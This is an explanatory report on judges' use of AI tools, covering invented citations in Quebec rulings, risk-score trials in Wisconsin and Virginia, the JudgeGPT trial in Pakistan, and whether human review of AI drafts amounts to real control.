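Sheehan had no power to decide whether the arbitrator had reached the right answer, only whether the breach had probably affected the outcome. Sheehan thought it had, because checking the sources properly might have led the arbitrator to reconsider. The ruling also cites a remark by Quebec's Court of Appeal that people who judge often discover a first impression was wrong when they try to write reasons for it. This fits the experiments with Chinese judges, who were less biased when they wrote their reasons before deciding. The parties had to choose a new arbitrator. Sheehan added that an award with a wrong reference need not always be set aside, for instance if AI played a minimal role or the issue was less important.

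The other Quebec dispute concerns a judge, and its facts are much less certain. In March 2026 the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Superior Court judgment cited precedents that did not exist. According to National's *Where's the source for this?*, the judgment awarded more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case, and the defendants have appealed, alleging that the judgment cites invented decisions of the Supreme Court of Canada.

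It is not known who used AI in this case, if anyone did. A false precedent might have come from a party's written argument, in which case the judge's mistake was to repeat it unchecked. Some later accounts treat the judge's use of AI as a fact, but National describes it as unconfirmed. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026), which covers the guidelines the province's courts have since issued, also describes it only as a possibility. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) adds that the judgment predates the court's own pilot of AI tools, which began on December 8, 2025. The court declined to comment further while the case was before the Court of Appeal.

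### Why invented citations are the errors people catch

In the two US cases and both Quebec disputes, the side that had lost raised the problem. It had a reason to look for mistakes and lawyers to find them. A losing party without a lawyer might never have noticed the mistakes, and the winning side has little reason to check.

An invented citation is also unusually easy to prove. A lawyer can enter the reference number in a database and see within a few minutes whether the case comes up, without forming an opinion about the law. Justice David Masuhara of British Columbia told National that he asks lawyers and litigants for full copies of the decisions they cite, because someone who has to produce the full text of an invented decision will usually discover that it does not exist.

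Vernier (2026), in *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA*, reports that by November 4, 2026, a database run by the company Courtready listed 284 Canadian decisions that noted faulty uses of AI. In 230 of them (81%), someone had cited a case that did not exist. The yearly total rose from 8 in 2024 to 104 in 2025 and 146 in the first nine months of 2026. Most of these errors came from the parties, chiefly people without lawyers, not from judges.

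Invented cases may make up less than 81% of all AI errors in court, because omissions are probably harder to notice. Suppose 100 AI-assisted documents each contain one serious error, which is an invented case in 20 of them and a missing fact or argument in the other 80. If people catch 90% of the invented cases and 10% of the omissions, they will find 18 invented cases and 8 omissions. Invented cases would then be 69% of the known errors but only 20% of all errors. The real proportions are unknown because nobody can count the omissions that went unnoticed.

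Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision Against You?*, argues that a faulty citation is the only reliable sign that a judge has used AI, and that detection therefore falls to the parties' lawyers. That is slightly too strong, since the Mississippi order also named the wrong parties, which was another sign of AI use. One judge in the federal survey had heard from a colleague about an AI-generated transcript summary that included a made-up witness. But in each of these cases, the text contained an error that a reader could find by checking the record.

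An omission gives the reader much less evidence of what went wrong. If Judge Lind signs the Halden draft, the company's lawyers will notice that the ruling never mentions the email on page 612. But judges do not discuss every document in a 900-page file, so the lawyers can't tell whether Lind read the email and thought it unimportant or never knew it was there. They have no reason to suspect AI in particular. They can appeal on the ground that the email was proper notice, but an appeal court may treat this as an ordinary disagreement about evidence.

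A slanted summary is even harder to detect. Suppose the summary mentioned the email but described it as "a general complaint about the delay". Every word would be defensible, but the summary would leave out that the manager had also reserved the company's rights, which is Halden's best argument that the email was formal notice. Someone would have to read the email itself to notice the slant, and the judge asked for a summary partly to avoid reading everything.

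As legal software gets better at retrieving real cases, invented citations should become rarer. Courts might take the decline as evidence that AI-assisted rulings have become reliable, even if as many summaries as before leave out something important.

### How often models guess, and how legal tools perform

Leading models differ enormously in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and allows them to decline. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model gets wrong out of all those it does not answer correctly:

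$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{questions declined}}.$$

The firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

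A rate of 59% means that the model gives a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it does not answer correctly, and declines the rest. If it answered 80 of 100 questions correctly, it would answer about 12 of the other 20 wrongly and decline 8. A model that answered only 40 correctly but had a rate of 11% would give about 7 wrong answers and decline 53. The first model answers twice as many questions correctly, but a judge who never checks would pick up more false statements from it.

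These rates are a poor guide to accuracy in court. The test covers many subjects, and a model could guess rarely overall but often about Colombian health law. It also measures how a model answers without looking anything up, whereas most legal products search a database first. And each question has a definite answer, so the test cannot show whether a model would summarize a contract dispute fairly or identify a missing argument.

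The Superior Court of Québec's pilot included a more relevant test. From December 2025 to March 2026, 22 judges tried out nine AI assistants, each built for a narrow task. Staff also put ten prepared questions or texts to each assistant. Five of the assistants used particular sources, such as the Civil Code or a guide to family law, to answer legal questions. All 50 of their answers quoted the expected passage word for word, but only 31 were complete, even though the testers could ask a follow-up question. The family law assistant did worst, with four complete answers out of ten.

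The test was small, and the court, which wrote the questions and marked the answers itself, warns that judges' real questions are harder. Still, the result is almost the reverse of what happened in the Quebec arbitration. A lawyer who looked up every quotation from the family law assistant would have found no mistakes, although six of its ten answers left something out.

The court documented fewer than ten hallucinations in 893 sessions and its own tests, and called the problem marginal. But that count includes only the hallucinations somebody noticed. In one of the prepared tests, an assistant that corrects legal citations invented an author's first name. Judges gave that assistant a 90.9% approval rating, among the highest in the pilot, and the court suggests they may not notice its occasional mistakes.

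## Do judges defer to machine advice?

The withdrawn rulings show that some judges have issued AI-assisted text without checking it, but not how often judges follow mistaken advice from a machine. Measuring that requires comparing decisions made with and without the advice. Most studies of this kind concern risk scores, and the results of the first large trial of a chatbot for judges came out in 2026.

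### A risk score trial in Wisconsin

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release the person until the case ends. The judge can accept a signed promise to return, called a signature bond, or require a cash deposit. A risk assessment tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to score how likely the person is to miss court or commit a new crime. The judge also receives a recommendation based partly on these scores.

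*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the first field trial of such a tool in court. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not influence the numbering, so chance effectively determined which scores the judge saw. The table shows the 1,891 cases from the first year.

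| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
| Cash bond, smaller | 132 (14.0%) | 130 (13.7%) |
| Cash bond, over $1,000 | 106 (11.2%) | 113 (11.9%) |
| Person missed court | 276 (29.3%) | 282 (29.7%) |
| New criminal activity | 264 (28.0%) | 259 (27.3%) |

Showing the score made almost no difference to these totals. The margin of error for the share of signature bonds is about four percentage points, so the trial could have missed a small shift but probably not a large one.

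Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, report that judges who saw the tool's recommendation followed it 70% of the time. That sounds like deference, but much of the agreement could be coincidence. The judge chose a signature bond in about 75% of cases even when the score was hidden. Suppose the tool also recommended one in 75% of cases. If the judge's decisions had nothing to do with the tool's recommendations, the two would still agree this often:

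$$0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.625.$$

A judge's decision can also be expected to agree with the tool's score, because both depend partly on the person's criminal record. Imai and colleagues found that people with higher scores received stricter decisions whether or not the judge saw the score.

To detect deference, researchers need to know how often judges agree with a score they have not seen. If judges agreed with the score 70% of the time when they saw it and 68% when they didn't, seeing it would have raised agreement by only two percentage points. If they agreed only 50% of the time without seeing it, the increase to 70% would be evidence of strong influence. A court that reports only how often its judges accept AI recommendations therefore doesn't provide enough information to tell whether they are deferring.

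The score may have changed some decisions even though the totals were identical, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. According to the trial's counts, 79% of women got a signature bond when the score was hidden and 84% when it was shown, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. Imai and colleagues call the evidence for such opposite changes suggestive.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the tool in the Dane County trial did not significantly change how often the judge treated someone as safe who went on to offend, or treated someone as risky who would not have. They also cite a later analysis of the trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which found that the tool's recommendations were less accurate than the judge's own decisions and unnecessarily harsh, so more deference would apparently have led to worse decisions.

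### Virginia, where the tool's influence fell

Virginia introduced a sentencing tool in 2003 that recommends alternatives to prison for offenders it scores as low-risk. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 convictions in the state. The tool's recommendations made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. They also shortened jail terms by almost a month on average.

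Judges influenced in this way were not necessarily over-relying on the tool. The state legislature adopted it to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, so a judge who followed a sound recommendation was using it as intended.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024) also studied Virginia, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they found that judges often overrode the tool and that its influence fell over time. If familiarity had made judges complacent, the tool's influence should have grown. But judges may have concluded that the tool was not useful, or returned to old habits once the reform was no longer new, so the decline doesn't show that they became better at spotting bad advice.

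When the judges departed from the advice, a defendant's age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than the tool recommended, and being Black was associated with longer ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias against people outside the judge's own group may explain the racial difference. A judge who departs from a tool's advice can therefore correct its mistakes or add new ones.

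### Which judges override well?

Suppose a tool gives the right answer in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and two judges each override it 20 times. Judge A overrides 12 wrong answers and 8 right ones, and ends up with 84 correct decisions. Judge B overrides 4 wrong answers and 16 right ones, and ends up with 68. Both judges agreed with the tool 80% of the time, but Judge A did better than the tool alone and Judge B did worse. The override rate is therefore a poor measure of how well a judge reviews the tool's answers.

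*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) looked for this difference among 62 real judges. The court had assigned cases to the judges at random, so their results could be compared. Some of the judges made better decisions than the algorithm would have. To find out how, the researchers used case reports to collect details that the algorithm had not used, such as aggravating circumstances and whether the defendant was homeless or lived in another state.

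The better judges were significantly less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having one did little to predict misconduct. The details also helped a computer model predict the better judges' decisions, but not the weaker judges' decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say the better judges may be systematically better at picking relevant signals from the extra information. They consider the evidence suggestive, since it comes from only 62 judges.

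This research supports keeping judges involved, since some of them have information that the tool lacks. It also shows that some overrides are mistakes. A judge who rejects a correct recommendation to release a defendant because of an irrelevant address is under-relying on the tool, and the defendant may spend weeks in jail as a result.

### The 2026 review's conclusion on over-reliance

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on automated systems or treat them as cognitive shortcuts. They base this on the Wisconsin result, the frequent overrides and the falling influence of risk assessment tools in Virginia. In their view, such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

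For risk scores this is a reasonable conclusion, because a tool that hardly changes judges' decisions cannot be leading them into many new mistakes. Research on other professionals supports it too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did tasks from their own jobs than when online workers judged matters in which they had no stake.

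The evidence is thin. The one randomized trial took place in a single county, and nearly all the other research is also American. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an earlier meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found small reductions in incarceration. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. The 2026 review also selected studies through targeted searches and its authors' knowledge of the field, not an exhaustive search.

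Most of these studies measure how much a tool changes decisions on average, not how often judges notice when it is wrong. The review also excludes software that generates documents, so its conclusion does not cover systems like the one that drafted the Halden ruling.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. At the end of 2024 its courts had 2.26 million pending cases, most of them in the trial courts. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a randomized trial of JudgeGPT, a chatbot for trial judges that the researchers built with the country's judiciary. The trial included 1,559 judges, about half of Pakistan's trial judges.

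JudgeGPT uses OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and retrieves from 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes. Its answers have footnotes that the judge can open to read the sources.

The researchers randomly assigned each judge to one of three groups. The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with practical assignments. It taught judges how to use JudgeGPT for research, summaries and drafting, and repeatedly told them to check its output for invented citations. The generic course covered technology and law more broadly. The usage figures come from the platform's records and are averages for everyone in the group, including judges who never logged in.

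| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Logins per judge | Prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in court work | 56 | 212 |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | 10 | 25 |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law | None | None |

Without targeted training, judges who had access to large language models made little use of them. Only about a quarter of these judges had been familiar with the technology before the trial.

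Districts where more of the judges were in the first group to receive targeted training resolved more cases. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that courts in the median district, where about 20% of judges had received it, resolved 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. Appeals did not rise, and if anything fell slightly per resolved case. Judges with targeted training did not report longer hours or a heavier workload than the control group.

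The researchers also examined opinions that judges wrote before and after the trial began. A language model compared pairs of opinions by the same judge and picked the better one. It picked the later opinion in 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. The researchers found no significant change in length, readability or the number of legal arguments, and no sign of more biased language about women or religion.

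### What judges asked JudgeGPT to do

The trial also recorded what judges typed, information that courts rarely have outside such a trial. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information about law, procedure or legal concepts. In about a fifth of prompts, the judge had already settled the substance and wanted JudgeGPT to write, edit or format the text.

Another fifth of the prompts were what Mehmood and colleagues call substantive delegation, in which judges asked JudgeGPT to assess the right decision, produce the reasoning or write an opinion without much input of their own. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" Another asked whether the accused in a smuggling case was entitled to bail. On average, a judge asked for the appropriate ruling in a specific case in 7.8% of their conversations.

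Judges who received targeted training used JudgeGPT more for improving text and summarizing documents than judges who took the generic course did. They used it less for open legal questions, where their training had warned that hallucination was likely. The researchers also found signs that these judges more often made the decision themselves and asked JudgeGPT to carry it out. As in Shenzhen, this protects against adopting the machine's outcome, but the machine can still produce a well-written defense of the judge's own mistake.

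However, the training also increased the total number of requests. The targeted group sent about 98% of all prompts, so its delegation rate must be close to the overall rate of one fifth. At 212 prompts per judge, that is about 42 delegating prompts each, whereas judges with generic training sent only 25 prompts each for all purposes. The targeted group therefore delegated more often in absolute terms, even though the training encouraged safer uses.

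A judge who delegates a question to JudgeGPT may still reject the answer. The judge in the brothers' case, for example, may have wanted a second opinion and then rejected it. The chat logs record what judges asked for, but the study did not trace how they used each answer, so the logs are not enough to determine how much real authority JudgeGPT had over the rulings.

### Did JudgeGPT cause the rise in resolved cases?

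Random assignment of judges is the trial's main strength, but it supports the results on use much better than the results on cases. Court statistics are available only by district, and the researchers had figures for only one year after the trial began, 2024. The control group did not take its course until 2025. The case results therefore compare districts by the percentage of their judges who were among the 487 starting the targeted training in March 2024, not the three groups in the table.

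That share depends partly on how many judges in a district volunteered, and volunteering was not random. A district where many judges signed up for an AI course may have been modernizing in other ways that year. Another 492 judges received JudgeGPT in September 2024, so the year's totals include some of their work. The researchers found that districts that ended up with more trained judges did not differ significantly from the others before the experiment, which makes other explanations less likely but does not rule them out.

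The effect is also surprisingly large. If only the trained judges worked faster, and they made up 20% of the district, a 6.3% rise in the district's total means each resolved about 32% more cases. Yet after 40 weeks they had sent little more than 200 prompts each. Judges in the trial reported deciding about 120 cases a month, so this is roughly one prompt for every five cases. JudgeGPT may have helped with the slowest cases, or trained judges may have shared what they learned with colleagues, but a gain of a third is still large for so little use.

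The number of cases closed by Pakistan's district courts also rose nationally, from 1.8 million in 2022 to 3.3 million in 2023 and almost 5 million in 2024. The researchers' method removes any change that added the same number of closed cases to every district. But when the whole country speeds up, the number of closed cases usually rises more in busy districts than in quiet ones. If busy districts also had more trained judges, some of the national rise could be mistaken for an effect of JudgeGPT. A separate analysis that accounts for the number of judges in each district still shows an increase, but a less certain one.

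Another problem is that the paper's summary statistics report a mean of 1.68 and a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges in a district, although a share cannot exceed 1. This may be a mistake in one table, but if the same values went into the main calculation, the 6.3% figure for a district with 20% trained judges would be wrong.

The trial also differed from its original plan. Ash and Mehmood (2024) preregistered it as *Courts of Tomorrow*, expecting about 800 judges in two groups, with the second starting some months after the first. They listed the quality of judgments as a primary outcome and the number of resolved cases as a secondary one. Mehmood and colleagues disclose the changes and attribute them mainly to the judiciary's needs and to data that became available later. Still, the result that attracted the most attention was not one of the original primary outcomes.

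The trial is strong evidence that training makes judges use a chatbot more, and moderate evidence that this helps courts resolve more cases. Figures for 2025 should help clarify these effects, since every group had finished its training by April of that year.

### Did the quality of rulings hold up?

A court could resolve more cases but also make more mistakes, and the trial's evidence that this didn't happen is weaker than it first appears. The appeal figures cover only appeals to other judges within the district courts. Mehmood and colleagues say it may take years to see how often higher courts reverse the rulings. Parties also appeal only if they are unhappy with the result, can afford an appeal and think they might win, so a mistake may never lead to an appeal.

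The comparison of opinions covers only 259 judges and uses texts they submitted through the course, so they may have submitted their better work. The registered plan was for the judicial academy to supply random samples of their judgments. The difference between 59% and 42% is also uncertain, because it passes only a lenient test of statistical significance and fails another that the researchers report. Part of the gap comes from the control group, whose later opinions won only 42% of the time, when about half would be expected if the opinions had stayed the same.

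The grader was GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model. To check its grading, two Pakistani lawyers independently compared 90 pairs of opinions. Excluding ties, they agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73.0%). But a model grader, like a human reader, can overrate polished prose, and it may also give higher grades to text that sounds like its own.

More importantly, the lawyers compared the opinions with each other rather than with the case files, and the grading criteria covered how well each opinion presented the facts and reasoned from them. The Halden draft would probably do well on this test, despite the missing email.

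After the trial began, 55% of judges in the control group said they used generative AI at least once or twice a week, and a detector classified about 15% of the text in the group's opinions as AI-generated. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT and training with whatever tools judges had found for themselves. If the control judges were already over-relying on another chatbot, the trial would not measure the over-reliance common to both groups.

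The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* points out that GPT-4 is an older model and argues that newer ones should bring larger gains. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but judges may catch a smaller share of the mistakes that remain, as in the earlier example of a court that buys a better AI.

The researchers did not plant wrong answers in JudgeGPT to see which judges would catch them, so they could not calculate an over-reliance rate. Stable appeal rates and good grades could mean that judges checked the tool's answers carefully, or that the answers were usually right and judges seldom checked them.

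### Why drafts may have more influence than scores

A judge in Dane County who disagreed with the risk score could choose a different bond. Rejecting the Halden draft takes more work, because Judge Lind must find the email in the file and write new reasons. If judges ignore advice partly because ignoring it is easy, the Dane County result is weak evidence of how they treat drafts.

A score is only one of several pieces of information a judge receives. In Dane County, the judge also had a police officer's account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defense about the person's job, family and ties to the area. The Halden summary, by contrast, is used in place of the evidence until someone opens the file.

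Drafts also come with reasons. A score of 5 out of 6 does not explain why this person might miss court, and a judge who has just heard about the person's steady job may easily set the score aside. The Halden draft explains why the claim fails and cites supporting cases. Judge Lind can check the reasons and the cases, but they also make it seem as if someone has already done the work of reaching the conclusion.

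However, a judge can check a chatbot's draft by looking up a cited case or asking the chatbot to show the page it relied on, while a score built into a form offers little to investigate. Many judges also have years of practice correcting clerks' drafts, which may help them find weak arguments, although fluent prose is weaker evidence of careful reading when software wrote it than when a clerk did.

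Over-reliance on drafts is also harder to measure, because many of the questions they cover have no agreed answer. In a bail case, researchers can at least check whether a released person came back to court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose to review risk assessment partly because its outcomes are relatively clear, so the best evidence comes from the area where mistakes are easiest to define.

### Has anyone tested judges with a flawed draft?

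No published experiment appears to have given sitting judges AI drafts or recommendations with known errors and measured how many they caught. Several studies with similar titles address a different question. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compared GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges who had decided the same simulated war crimes appeal in an earlier experiment. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences chosen by three models with those chosen by 123 retired judges. Neither study tested how judges use a machine's advice.

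The closest test so far of whether judges defer to machine advice used law students. The Superior Court of Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, which it can grant when the debtor never responds. Staff lawyers have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 requests that the court had granted and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

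The researchers then built an assistant that checks each requirement, recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", and quotes the passage it relied on. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 real cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. They used the assistant in half of the reviews. Students with the assistant judged requirements correctly about 5 percentage points more often and took 26% less time. They made 62% fewer errors on the amount owed at the time the original lender wrote off the debt.

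The assistant made mistakes of its own, none planted by the researchers, and students caught most of them. On nearly every requirement, though, students accepted a wrong recommendation in a few cases that students without the assistant had got right. Worledge and colleagues treat these cases as over-reliance. The losses were smaller than the gains from correct recommendations, so students still did better with the assistant than without it.

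This is encouraging for narrow, factual checks. Each recommendation concerned one requirement, came with a quotation and had an answer that reviewers could agree on. The students also had more than twice as long as the court's staff, and nobody expected them to clear a backlog. A judge who receives a complete draft does not have a list of separate questions to check, and quotations do not show what the draft leaves out.

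A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give judges an invented file like Halden's, with no real parties at risk, and randomly give half of them a draft that leaves out the email. They would count how many judges in each group mention the email. If 60% mentioned it without a draft and 40% with one, a trial with about 100 judges in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The JudgeGPT trial recruited more than seven times as many judges in total.

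## When does a judge's final say stop being real control?

Governments and courts often defend judicial AI by saying that a person still makes the final decision. heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court* reports the German assurance that a human must always decide a legal dispute and answer for it personally, that AI may only assist, and that human supervision will catch its errors. China's Supreme People's Court takes much the same position.

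The objection is that the tool may already have steered the process by the time the judge signs. Its summary determines which facts the judge sees, and its first draft sets a starting point that the judge may find hard to move away from. Disagreeing takes extra work and sometimes an explanation, and the judge has little time for either. The judge keeps formal authority, but real authority may have passed to the tool. The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

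### How a draft could steer the judge

A ruling contains many smaller decisions, such as which filing to read first, how to order the events and which facts deserve attention. In *Invisible Judgments*, US magistrate judge Dominguez Braswell (2026) calls these "micro-judgments" and writes that by the time judges sit down to decide, "much of the deciding has already happened".

Law clerks also make such choices when they write memos for judges, but an AI system makes them all in seconds and shows the judge only a polished answer. Dominguez Braswell considers this far more dangerous than hallucination. This step of the argument hardly needs testing, because judges can't weigh a document they don't know about. But it assumes that the judge never opens the file and that nobody mentions the document in court. Halden's lawyers could point to the email at the hearing, while a litigant without a lawyer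 might not realize that it matters.

The idea that a draft acts as an anchor has less support. Dominguez Braswell cites a study of 167 US magistrate judges in which anchoring and framing influenced decisions, and a later one in which irrelevant numbers skewed damages and sentences. Judges are clearly open to anchoring by numbers, but a judge can't move partway from "Halden gave no notice" as she could from a sentence of 24 months. The statement may still influence her, perhaps by making her look for reasons to agree, but the experiments on numbers don't show how strongly.

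Rejecting a draft also takes more work than accepting it, especially where an institution requires an explanation. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that some US agencies require staff who override an algorithm to justify it in writing and get a supervisor's approval, and suggests that researchers evaluate the practice. These requirements could be useful because many overrides are mistakes, but like China's deviation warnings, they make agreeing the easier choice.

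### Hours per case in Shenzhen

Shenzhen's caseload gives a rough idea of how much time judges have to question a draft. Zheng's figures imply 495 cases per judge in 2024 and 744 in 2025. If a judge works 1,800 hours a year (225 days of eight hours), the time available per case is

$$\frac{1{,}800}{495} \approx 3.6 \text{ hours in 2024}, \qquad \frac{1{,}800}{744} \approx 2.4 \text{ hours in 2025}.$$

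That time has to cover all the judge's work, including hearings, mediation, meetings and writing. A judge who spent all 2.4 hours reading a 900-page file like Halden's would have less than ten seconds per page. The size of the drop is uncertain because Newsgd, a Guangdong news site, gives an earlier count of nearly 600 cases per judge, which would mean about 3 hours per case.

Judges who work 1,800 hours can spend at most 2.4 hours on the average case. They can still spend two days on a hard case if they finish a dozen simple loan disputes in minutes. The calculation leaves out the hours of assistants, who also do some of the work.

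The drop also doesn't prove that judges now think less about each case. Suppose that in 2024 a judge spent 1.5 of the 3.6 hours on clerical tasks, and that software cut this to 0.3 hours. The judge would have about 2.1 hours to hear and decide the case in both years.

Whether the judge keeps real control depends largely on whether reading the file counts as clerical work. According to the Southern Metropolis Daily's report on a Shenzhen white paper from September 2026, the system in some situations reduces a day of reading and sorting to a few tens of minutes, after which the judge checks and corrects the result. Some of that day went into typing out names and dates, and losing that work does no harm. But a judge who spent a day with the Halden file would probably also have come across page 612.

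The white paper reports that the appeal rate fell by 48% and the rate at which higher courts changed rulings or sent them back fell by 65%. This is some evidence against neglect by judges, because careless judging should normally raise both rates. However, the city's appeal judges have the same system, so a fact missing from the trial judge's summary could be missing from theirs too. The white paper attributes the court's results to better management, specialized trial teams and staff motivation as well as AI.

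Lack of time matters most when a draft is wrong. Suppose a judge needs 2 hours to check and accept a draft, or 6 to check it, reject it and write another. If the judge rejects a share $r$ of drafts, the average case takes $2 + 4r$ hours. A judge with 3.6 hours per case can reject 40% of drafts, but one with 2.4 hours can reject only 10%. If 15% of drafts have serious defects, the second judge will run out of time before correcting them all. These numbers are invented, and quicker checking would leave more time for rejections, but a caseload can limit disagreement in this way even if nobody discourages it.

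### Reading the file before or after the draft

Even if Judge Lind has time to read the Halden file properly, the order in which she reads it affects what she is likely to notice.

| Order | Will she see the email? | What the AI can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, then signature | Only if something prompts her to check the file | The facts, the outcome and the reasons |
| Summary, her decision, then draft | Only if the summary mentions it | The facts and the reasons |
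| File, her decision, then draft | Probably | The reasons, and whether she changes her mind |

If the judge starts with the draft, she looks for mistakes in it, and nothing looks wrong. Even if she finds the email, she will already have read the draft's confident statement that Halden never gave notice, and may take the email for an ordinary complaint. If she reads the file first, she has to work out for herself whether Halden gave notice, and the email is the most important document she has. She can then use the draft to test her view. If it cites a case that changes her mind, she will be able to say why.

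Deciding first also carries a risk. Dominguez Braswell favors tools that record a judge's first instinct and show it again later, but warns that a badly designed tool could reinforce that instinct instead of testing it.

One way to find out who controls the outcome is to ask what judges would have decided with the opposite draft. Suppose 100 judges receive the Halden file with a draft that dismisses the claim, and another 100 receive it with one that allows the claim. If 70 judges in the first group and 30 in the second dismiss the claim, switching the draft changes the dismissal rate by 40 percentage points. If 50 in each group dismiss it, the choice of draft makes no difference to the overall rate.

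A large difference is not always bad, since a judge who learns something from a good draft should change her mind. She has real control if she follows sound drafts and rejects unsound ones, even if she ends up agreeing with nearly all of them. She has lost that control if her rulings follow the draft whether or not it is sound.

### Is writing the reasons part of deciding?

In Shenzhen, the judge chooses the outcome and the model then writes the reasons. This assumes that the judge has finished deciding before the writing starts. But if a judge decides that Halden's email was not notice and tries to explain why, she has to say what clause 14 requires, and she may discover that the email meets every requirement. She would then have to change the outcome. A language model would write a plausible explanation anyway, and she might never notice the problem.

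On this view, writing reasons is part of deciding, because it rules out results that the judge cannot justify. In a related argument in *Justice Not Found*, Paar (2026) contends that an AI system's ability to present facts, evidence and law just as a judge would does not show that it can do a judge's work.

Clerks have long drafted opinions, and judges who edit and adopt those drafts are still thought to be deciding the cases. This is the usual defense of judges who use AI drafts, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks a judge must write every word. But a clerk who can't make the argument work can tell the judge. Dominguez Braswell counts a good clerk who pushes back among the few things that show judges their own leanings. A chatbot can also argue the other side, but usually only if the judge asks. Judges may also have always relied too much on clerks. Dominguez Braswell admits to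 being unable to reconstruct every small choice behind a ruling that began with a clerk's memo.

The evidence is mixed on whether writing out reasons reduces judges' bias. Chinese judges were less biased when they wrote their reasons before deciding. But Posner and Saran point out that in the simulated war crimes appeal, US federal judges favored a sympathetic defendant, while their written rationales gave standard legal reasons and never mentioned sympathy. Writing had not removed the influence of sympathy, and a reader of the rationales would not have known about it.

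Both findings could be right if writing weakens improper influences without eliminating them. A judge who leaves the writing to a model therefore loses a useful check on her decision, though she may still have made the decision herself.

### Green's critique of human oversight

Rules on government algorithms seldom specify when the official must read the file or who must write the reasons. They mostly require that a person be involved. Green reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and found three approaches:

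- Twenty documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Green argues that an agency can avoid such a rule by having someone approve the output without really examining it.
- Fourteen emphasize human discretion. This helps only if people know when to use it, and Green cites evidence that they often don't. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. US judges often overrode advice to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score.
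- Seven require "meaningful" involvement, which generally means that reviewers can disagree with the system, understand it and consider all the relevant information. But in some experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. People also gave more weight to whatever the algorithm emphasized, without realizing it.

Green also sees a contradiction in the reviewer's job. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes. In Green's view, evaluating a prediction is harder than making one. This is only partly true of legal drafts, because looking up a citation is much easier than finding the right case. But to be sure that a summary is complete, Judge Lind has to read the file, which is the work she hoped to avoid.

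Green's main example from the courts is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a risk assessment tool. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the tool's scores in sentencing, as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court "would have imposed the same sentence regardless". Green replies that a tool can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so judges who may use it only when it makes no difference have no reason to use it.

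The court could answer that a score might lead a judge to look again at the evidence and reach a different conclusion for independent reasons. The score would then have influenced the decision, but the judge would still have controlled it. However, it is hard to tell from a written judgment whether this happened, and even the judge may not know.

According to Green, human oversight can make matters worse, because it reassures people about tools they would not trust to work alone. That reassurance is false if the reviewers cannot catch a tool's errors. Austria's public employment service, for instance, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics raised concerns.

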